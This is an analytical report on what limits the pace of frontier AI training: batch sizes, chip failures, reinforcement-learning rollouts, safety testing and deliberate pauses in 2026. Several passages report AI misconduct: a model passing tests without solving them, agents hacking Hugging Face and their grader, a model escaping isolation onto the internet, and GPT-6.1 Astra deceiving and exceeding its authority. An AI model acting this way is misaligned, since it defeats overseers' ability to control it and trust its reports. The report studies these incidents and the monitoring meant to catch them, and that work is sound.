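Larger runs can also use larger batches, but they still need more steps. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. A run on 100 times as much text could therefore use batches about ten times as large, but would still need about ten times as many steps.

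The developers of the largest *K2-Horizon* model originally planned batches of 67 million tokens. In tests on small models, halving the batch size lowered the final training loss by 3% to 5%. On text outside the training data, the gain was about 1% at best, and one model did very slightly worse. The developers still chose 34 million tokens, which doubled the number of steps that had to happen one after another, from about 225,000 to 450,000.

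### Moving data between chips

Adding chips without enlarging the batch gives each chip a smaller share of the work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, reports how this affected the training of a model with 405 billion weights. When the engineers went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Each chip did 400 trillion operations a second instead of 430 trillion, so doubling the number of chips made training about 1.86 times as fast.

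That is a small loss, but it grows as developers divide the work further. Chips have to move numbers between memory and processor, and from one chip to another, as well as calculate with them. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth, but it cuts the data to be moved only to a quarter. If the pieces become small enough, the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

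Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled training on current chips and found that, for a three-month run, utilisation starts to fall substantially at about 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known model at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Runs larger than 10²⁸ FLOP would still be possible, but would need disproportionately more chips.

At about 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month training run reaches a limit that adding chips cannot overcome. Even a tiny message takes time to pass between chips, and each training step needs many exchanges in sequence. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers, four exchanges per layer and 9 microseconds per exchange. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently,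 the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights.

Both limits are proportional to the square of the run's length. A run half as long has time for half as many steps, so it can train a model half the size on half the text, which takes a quarter of the computation. The efficient limit is 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run, about 10²⁷ for one month and about 6 × 10²⁵ for one week. This is a serious obstacle to making very large runs very short.

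These figures are rough, because the formula squares most of its inputs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their estimate of the efficient limit to be right only to within a factor of 10 to 100. Their estimate assumes batches of about 4 million tokens, but Meta used 16 million for Llama 3, which would raise the limit 16-fold if nothing else changed. When Epoch AI assumed that batch sizes could grow faster with the amount of training data, the limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit, although it is unclear how much performance they would lose. The limits for month-long and week-long runs may therefore be much higher than the baseline figures.

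### Broken chips

In most large runs, all the chips have to finish each step together, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. The software then has to replace the broken chip and resume from the last checkpoint.

During 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times because software handled the other interruptions.

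Later systems have done better at similar or larger scales. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 chips.

At about 100,000 chips, though, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting took up to 10 minutes in their tests. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. A cluster three times as large as the 32,000-chip one would then do only about 40% more useful work.

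Their solution is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with slightly smaller batches. The stopped group copies the current weights from a working one and rejoins. This cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%. In a test on 256 chips, the changing batch size did not significantly harm the finished model.

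The 44% may be too pessimistic as a general figure. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight chips, as in the Llama 3 cluster, the same rate on 100,000 chips would mean one failure every 50 minutes rather than every 18. With 10-minute restarts, about 80% of the time would be useful even without the new system. Developers can reduce the time lost to failures through better engineering, whereas the critical batch size depends on how models learn.

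### Unstable training

Training can also go wrong even when every chip is working. The loss sometimes jumps, and if it does not recover, the developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps since then.

This happened often with the largest *K2-Horizon* model. Its developers usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times they had to go further back. Late in the first part of the run, they restarted from one checkpoint more than 40 times because the loss kept jumping soon afterwards. They got past this stretch only by going back another 500 steps. Even when they went back furthest, they repeated only 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the whole run. But extra chips do not prevent these delays, and developers can't plan for them precisely.

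Other teams have had very different experiences with instability. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes several early runs that stopped improving after some of the model's experts had collapsed. One intended remedy had no effect because a bug in the code had set its strength to zero. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to a checkpoint did not stop the jumps from returning. Its developers solved the problem by limiting extreme values inside the model and temporarily changing how it chose experts after each jump, which added little training time. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one jump in an entire run, after its developers had learned to detect the early signs. Developers seem able to avoid instability, but mostly when they have dealt with it before.

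### When it pays to wait

If more chips can't shorten a run, a developer who wants to use more computation can train for longer. But better chips and methods will appear during the run, so beyond a certain length the developer would do better to start later.

Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and commits to chips and methods at the start. The useful computing power that a dollar buys grows at a steady rate *g*. If the run starts at time *s* and ends at the deadline *T*, the total useful computation is proportional to

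(*T* − *s*) × e^(*gs*)

The first part is the length of the run, which shrinks as the developer waits. The second is the quality of the chips and methods, which grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

*T* − *s* = 1/*g*

For a run of length *L*, each unit of time by which the start is delayed raises the value of every remaining day by a fraction *g* but loses a fraction 1/*L* of the run. While *L* is longer than 1/*g*, the gain is bigger than the loss, so a small delay is worthwhile.

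Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms make computation three times as effective and better hardware provides 1.35 times as much of it per dollar, a combined 4.05-fold improvement. The growth rate *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40 a year, so 1/*g* is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure and could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year.

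The group's first version of this calculation, in 2022, gave about 15 months. It used almost the same rate of hardware improvement but assumed, based on research into image recognition, that algorithms improved only about 1.7-fold a year. Nearly all of the drop to 8.6 months comes from the higher estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

The 2022 version included a case where budgets also grew, which shortened the result to about two and a half months. Epoch AI now gives this case less weight because a developer with more money can add new chips to a run that has already started.

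### Why actual runs are shorter

Epoch AI also found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 leading language models released since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in computation.

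Known runs are much shorter than the limit. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took about two months, and even the high estimate for GPT-4.5 is under five and a half months. Developers also may not choose a run's length the way the calculation assumes. New generations of chips arrive a year or more apart, so waiting another month often brings no better hardware. Companies also keep using their chips after a run ends, so buying them early wastes less money than the formula implies.

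The group replies that its figure is an upper bound. Its researchers accept that developers mostly decide when to stop a run by weighing the improvement they still see during training against the attention and customers they would lose by releasing late. Those pressures shorten runs further, which is consistent with an upper bound. This defence is reasonable, but it means the formula can't predict how long the next frontier run will take.

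The bound is also less strict than it looks, because developers can improve a run during training. Meta changed Llama 3's data mix several times during pretraining. *K2-Horizon* reports replacing the data mix after 210,000 steps and continuing from the same weights. Developers have reason to delay a run only for improvements that require starting over, such as a new network design.

### If software improved much faster

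The formula depends on the speed of progress, so the bound would fall if AI systems sped up research. Epoch AI's published estimates don't cover this case. The table shows a new calculation using Epoch AI's formula. It keeps hardware progress at 1.35-fold a year and varies how long it takes for better software to double what the same amount of computation can do.

| Software doubling time | Longest worthwhile run |
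|---|---|
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 8.6 months |
| 6 months | 7.1 months |
| 3 months | 3.9 months |
| 1 month | 1.4 months |

If training methods became twice as efficient every month, starting a long run early would be a serious mistake. Suppose one developer begins an 8.6-month run today, and another with the same chips waits 7.2 months and then trains for 1.4, so that both finish on the same day. The second developer has only a sixth of the chip time, but its methods are almost 150 times as efficient, so it does about 24 times as much useful computation.

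A 1.4-month run would not be unusual today, since Olmo 3's pretraining took about that long. Training the largest models in that time would require more chips or less computation. Fitting GPT-4.5's estimated 90 to 165 days into 1.4 months would take about two to four times as many chips, and somewhat more if utilisation fell. A developer in a software intelligence explosion could also keep the same chips and use less computation, because a few months of software progress at that pace would more than make up for the reduction.

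## What sets the length of post-training?

Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up than pretraining because the model generates its own training data, and each update changes the model that generates the next batch. Reinforcement learning took more than half of Olmo 3's nine days of post-training, and it takes much longer for some larger models.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A step starts with a batch of tasks. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and the training software compares each attempt's score with the others for the same task:

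advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the tasks have to be hard enough that some attempts fail and easy enough that some pass.

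The chips that generate rollouts then load the new weights, and the next step begins. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generating rollouts takes 50% to 80% of each step.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the simplest arrangement, each update waits until every rollout in the batch has finished. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of answers in mathematics and programming were more than ten times the median length. Most chips therefore finish early and wait for the last few rollouts. This wait can take up nearly half of the total rollout time, according to *Seer* (2025).

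More chips can generate more rollouts at once, but they do little to speed up any single one. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. *Part II* (2025), a paper on a training system called ROLL Flash, reports that adding chips only marginally reduces the delay from long rollouts.

Developers could drop the slowest rollouts, but these often contain the long chains of reasoning that Hu and colleagues consider most valuable for training. Dropping them would also push the model towards shorter answers. Restarting rollouts from the beginning after other jobs or hardware faults interrupt them would create a similar bias, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it, so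 that an interrupted rollout can continue where it stopped.

Agents also have to wait for other software. A model learning to program may install packages, run tests and read the results many times in one rollout. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that such waits take up a large fraction of agents' rollout time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, gives figures for a model with 501 billion weights. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and only about 2% took longer than an hour. But about one step in five included a rollout that took more than six hours.

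### How four hours becomes 83 days

Suppose the slowest rollout in every batch takes four hours and 500 updates must run one after another. Even if scoring and updating take no time, the run lasts 500 × 4 = 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. It would take about three and a half days with ten-minute rollouts and 500 days with day-long ones. Five hundred updates is not especially many, since Olmo 3.1 had 2,300.

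Longer tasks could slow self-improvement, because a model learning to carry out whole research projects may need rollouts that last hours or days.

Developers can reduce the wait by using each batch of rollouts for several updates. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes 16 rounds of updates per batch. At that rate, 500 updates would need 32 batches, and the four-hour example would take a little over five days.

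By the last of the 16 updates, however, the model has changed since it wrote the rollouts. To keep training stable, standard methods ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much. MiniMax's developers found that this excluded rare words such as "Wait" and "However", which often mark where the model reconsiders its reasoning. They designed a method that keeps these tokens. In a test on a 32-billion-weight model, it matched a competing method in half as many steps.

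Another option is to make the model write faster. MiniMax designed M1 to write 100,000 tokens with about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 needs. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. Reflection's version makes Beam write 1.9 to 3.0 times as fast without changing the probabilities of its answers. If the model spent all four hours in the example writing, that speed-up would cut the run from 83 days to between 28 and 44. It would not shorten the time spent waiting for tests.

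Developers might also train mostly on quick tasks, if the skills carry over to slow ones. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a part of the run with no search tasks. This is encouraging evidence that skills transfer between subjects, but it doesn't show that they transfer from short tasks to long ones.

### Training on slightly older rollouts

Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes the wait at the end of each batch. One group of chips keeps generating rollouts, and another updates the weights as soon as enough are ready. Slower rollouts continue in the background and enter a later update, after the weights have changed.

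Systems differ in what they do with the unfinished rollouts. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes loading the new weights in the middle of a rollout, so that different versions of the model write its beginning and end. Reflection did the same for Beam. Meituan's system instead keeps several versions running, so that each rollout comes from a single version. In tests on public benchmarks, it was up to 2.12 times as fast overall as synchronous training, and the models learned about equally well.

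Most systems of this kind need some control over how old a rollout can be, and a strict limit reduces the time they save. If a four-hour rollout may be at most five updates old, only about five updates can happen while the model is writing it. The updates then come about 48 minutes apart, so 500 of them take about 17 days instead of 83. With a limit of 24 updates, the run would take three and a half days if the trainer could finish an update every ten minutes and the older rollouts were just as useful.

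Older rollouts can be less useful because training has to correct for the difference between the model that wrote them and the model learning from them. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that these corrections can become very large when applied to whole rollouts, which makes the updates noisier. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that discarding the oldest rollouts may disproportionately remove harder problems, because long attempts have more time to become outdated.

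Many practitioners still preferred synchronous training for its stability when *Seer* came out in November 2025. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) describes most large-scale systems as still synchronous. Beam is good evidence that asynchronous training can work at a large scale. Its training tokens came from weights that were five updates old on average, and training remained stable for about four weeks. But Reflection also set a deadline for each type of task and discarded rollouts that missed it, so the run still lost some slow attempts.

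### How long recent runs took

| Model | Weights | Stage | Time | Chips | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 16 billion | All post-training | about 10 days | 16 to 64 | about 4,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | Reinforcement learning | 3 weeks | 512 | about 258,000 |
| Beam | 501 billion | Main reinforcement learning run | about 4 weeks | up to about 10,500 | up to about 7 million |

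The GPU-hours for MiniMax-M1 and Beam are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The chips are of different generations, so the hours are not directly comparable.

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the Italian company Engineering Group. Post-training took ten days, about a quarter of the 41 days that the training stages took in total, but used only 4,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours (1.6%). It used 17 chips on average, while pretraining used up to 512.

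Those few chips also ran inefficiently, with utilisation staying well below 10%, compared with an average of 21% in pretraining. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low utilisation to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation, pauses for testing and small batches. EngGPT2's post-training was mainly supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so post-training can take a noticeable part of the schedule even without a long reinforcement learning run.

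MiniMax reports that renting the chips for M1's reinforcement learning cost $534,700. Reflection used newer chips for Beam, and up to 20 times as many, but its run took a week longer. The company used the extra capacity to do much more training. The main run produced more than 80 million rollouts, with up to 110,000 in progress at once. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated rollouts for every chip that updated the weights.

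### A growing share of training

Post-training accounted for less than 0.2% of the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Beam's main reinforcement learning run, however, lasted longer than its pretraining, which took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. The reinforcement learning run used at most about twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining, assuming it ran on its peak of 10,500 chips throughout. Its share of the total FLOP was probably smaller than its share of GPU-hours, since generating text tends to use chips inefficiently.

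These two models come from different companies, and EngGPT2 had a small post-training share as recently as 2026, so we can't tell from them how quickly the share is growing across the industry. But Beam's scores were still improving when its run ended, so developers have a reason to train for longer.

Research on how to divide a fixed computing budget suggests that the trend has limits. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models with 20 million to 680 million weights. Weak base models benefited more from further pretraining, but once a base model was strong enough, it was better to give reinforcement learning a larger share of the computation. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning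 rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result comes from a model close to Beam's size. Both also concern computation rather than calendar time, and reinforcement learning could take up most of the schedule while using less than half of the computation.

### Why developers repeat post-training

Developers often discover problems with the tasks only when a model attempts them. During Beam's run, the model found ways to pass tests without solving the problems. Reflection's staff updated the instructions for the model that checked for cheating, and removed faulty tasks after each round of experiments. They also changed the mix of tasks five times, and added harder programming problems when the run was 83% complete. An earlier version of the model had written the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so some post-training had to happen before the final attempt.

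Repeated post-training can also lead to new releases, as it did with Olmo 3.1. Before V4, DeepSeek released R1, an updated R1, V3.1 and V3.2, all built on the original V3 design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

79% of the way through Beam's run, the model solved 35% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and the final checkpoint solved 41%. Researchers inside a company could start using the earlier checkpoint about six days sooner, which would shorten the generation time but would give them a somewhat weaker assistant.

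### Training specialists in parallel

Developers can also split reinforcement learning into separate runs. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then used distillation to combine their abilities in a single model. This distillation replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

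In this form of distillation, the new model (the student) writes an answer, and a specialist calculates its own probability for each possible next token at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The student gets detailed feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a whole rollout.

The specialists can train at the same time if the developer has enough chips to run them all. If ten of them each need two weeks and merging takes one, the process takes three weeks, compared with 20 weeks for training on the ten subjects one after another. A developer can later improve the programming specialist without retraining the others, but has to repeat the merge. DeepSeek reports that its software for long rollouts and merging substantially speeds up the model release cycle, but gives no figures.

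Reflection used two specialist models for Beam, one for agent tasks and one for conversation and safety. Supervised fine-tuning on their outputs did not fully reproduce both sets of abilities, so the company added a distillation stage. The length of the student model's answers and the probabilities it gave them levelled off after about 50 steps, which suggests that merging can be quick. The merged model scored 40.2 on DeepSWE, below the agent specialist's 43.4, but outscored the specialist on several other programming tests.

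Distillation can't begin until the specialist models are good enough to learn from. If one of them needs 83 days of reinforcement learning on slow tasks, the finished model will take at least that long, even if the other specialists are ready sooner.

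## How long do testing and safety review hold up a model?

After post-training, the developer still has to test what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Since 2025, outside testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks to help. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also deliberately held up training runs and releases, for between 11 days and about four months.

Delays to training or to internal use can slow self-improvement. Tests between internal use and the public launch mostly don't.

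### What developers test, and when

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. To measure a dangerous ability, testers might ask the model questions about virology or have it try to break into a practice network. In alignment tests, they give it ordinary-looking work and check whether it misreports what it did or goes beyond what the user authorised. In red-teaming, they try to get past the model's safeguards, as an attacker would.

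Software can run and score many of these tests, and a developer with enough chips can ask ten thousand questions at once. Tests of agents take longer because extra chips do little to speed up a single six-hour attempt. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is slow for the same reason.

Later training can make a checkpoint's test results out of date, as it did with Olmo 3.1's safety score. A test on an early checkpoint can miss an ability that appears later, or find a fault that the developer later fixes. Safeguards also have to work with the final model, and the filters around it may not be ready until shortly before launch.

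Testers can save time by preparing on an early checkpoint and repeating the test on the final one. For example, a new test might take three weeks to build and two days to run. If testers build it during training, it adds only two days afterwards, compared with more than three weeks if they first see the model when training ends.

### Work that extra chips can't hurry

Some tests are trials with human participants. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do at a task like planning a laboratory procedure. If the task takes four weeks, the trial takes at least four weeks, however many people take part. Recruiting participants and marking their work take more time. The researchers could start with an early checkpoint, but the results would then be for a model that may be weaker than the released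 one.

Expert red-teaming is easier to divide among many people. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts attack several checkpoints of GPT-5 over several weeks. But some of the work has to happen in order, because the developer has to fix a weakness before the experts can check whether the fix works and whether it has created a new problem.

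Building new tests can take longer than running them. Researchers need new tests when models solve the old ones or learn to recognise them. They have to write the tasks, confirm that a capable model could complete them and check the scoring. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it wanted would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment of the model.

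### How long outside testers had

miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published testing times and then spot-checked the results. Most of the figures come with quotations from developers' system cards or from the testers' own reports. METR and SecureBio are independent evaluators, and the British and American testers are government bodies.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time | Working days |
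|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | recruitment began about 7 months before launch | not stated |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | one-week window | about 5 |
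| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | about 6 |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. None of the tests in the table with a stated length lasted that long. The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended minimum.

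GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before its 7 August launch, but had to deliver preliminary results on 1 August.

Outside testing probably became shorter after GPT-4, but it's unclear by how much. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment, and many experts may have had access for only part of that time. For GPT-4o, red-teamers started work on unfinished versions about two and a half months before the May 2024 launch. The decline was also uneven. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 but three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. Many developers don't publish testing times, so the known cases may not be typical.

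Adding these periods together also doesn't give the total delay, because several outside groups can test a model at once while the company runs its own tests. Some testing also happens before training is finished. METR, for example, tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A week of outside testing may therefore add no time to the schedule, though results from an earlier checkpoint apply to slightly different weights from those of the released model.

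For small updates, though, the EU's recommended testing period could be longer than the training. Olmo 3.1 needed 21 days of extra training, and 20 business days of testing would take 28 calendar days. If testing could start only when training ended, it would take up more than half of the schedule.

### Complaints about short tests

METR said it did its work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks", and most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice".

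Short tests are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it, because testers often need several attempts to find the instructions and tools that bring out its full ability. A short test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but if the model fails for three days, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or whether they needed another week.

OpenAI says automation makes testing faster. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, some of which involve no major new training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

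The reply is convincing for tests that already exist. A company with a good test of hacking ability can run it on every checkpoint, which may reveal more than a single long test at the end. But automation does little for a group like Apollo, whose experiments do not exist yet. OpenAI also kept expert-led "deep dives" to check that its automated tests measured the right things, so it did not expect automation to replace slower work completely.

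Testing can also slow down as models become more dangerous to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI then required stronger isolation for both evaluations and training. Many tests of its upcoming Astra models had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

### Reviews before internal use

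A safety review slows self-improvement most directly when researchers can't use the model until the review is finished. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model, so a Critical rating can hold up training itself.

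OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company reviews a model and its safeguards before each new stage of use. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, the company makes it available to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

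The review before internal deployment comes when a new model is about to become useful to researchers. In the research stage, the model is protected mainly by isolation. OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring for internal deployment, because employees may want to give the model access to the company's code, messages and computer systems. A two-week review delays the model's help with its successor by two weeks, unless researchers can already use it for some work in an isolated environment.

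OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. Monitoring also continues to use computing power after a review ends. In August, the company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If both had to share a fixed number of chips, generating rollouts that would otherwise take ten days would take 12. A developer with spare chips could avoid most of that delay.

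### Deliberate holds in 2026

| Developer | What it held up | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | about four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | summer, announced 18 August | two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | announced 18 August | reportedly still on hold in mid-September |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | after an incident on 20 September | 11 days |
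| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | announced 28 September | missed its planned October launch |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November to January 2027 | at least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August holds to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company treated Critical capability as a possibility from 7 August. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

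Right after the attack, OpenAI paused runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, but it did not stop all training. It restarted work in stages, examining each type separately and moving safety and alignment research to the new systems first. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

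OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that the run was still on hold in mid-September. The delay did not stop OpenAI from releasing a better model. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 16 days after the company announced the holds.

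The new isolation failed on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access by using a configuration mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account. Together with the two-week pause, that makes 25 days of stopped work in about three months, although the two stops did not cover exactly the same work. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

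OpenAI had trained GPT-6.1 Astra far enough to plan an October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported its actions or exceeded its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users.

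This hold may have affected customers more than research, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. These faults would also make a model less trustworthy as a research assistant, though. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which the company considered too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for general release, may also have affected customers more than research.

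Anthropic later delayed its next model before training began, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

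Anthropic is using the delay to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security, mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run models, and more than 100 others are following them.

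Six weeks is almost as long as the 44.5-day pretraining run for Olmo 3. Anthropic's progress could be set back by less than six weeks, because the company can keep improving its existing base models while it waits, or by more, if the staff who moved would otherwise have been making those improvements.

Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The release pause is meant to last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

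### The 14-day rule and the proposed legal wait

Anthropic also has a rule aimed specifically at self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may become longer.

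Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for new models with significantly greater abilities, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build another. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents the model from starting on its successor immediately. The requirement would also set a minimum time between model generations.

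The 14-day wait and the company's own clearance process both start when training ends, so the rule delays capabilities research only if clearance would have taken less than 14 days. If clearance takes ten days, the 14-day rule adds four days, a 60-day wait would add 50, and a 90-day wait would add 80.

Research would continue during the wait, but with the previous model. If the new model is only slightly better at research, the company loses little progress. It loses much more if the new model can do work that the old one can't, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most needed.

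To work well, a legal wait would have to apply to checkpoints from before the end of training. Otherwise, a company could let a nearly finished model start work on its successor while the final version waited. The law would also need to define capabilities research clearly, because some research could make a model both safer and more capable, for example a better way of detecting mistakes in its reasoning.

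The wait is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on models whose abilities grow faster than their safeguards. Under the testing proposals, regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable.

### Can outsiders check the dates?

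Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its own security is good enough. The blog argues that the 14-day rule is just as hard to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety, and has not promised to publish a log of how it uses the model. Other critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as caution.

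Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, which listed it as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This evidence doesn't establish the exact dates or the company's reasons.

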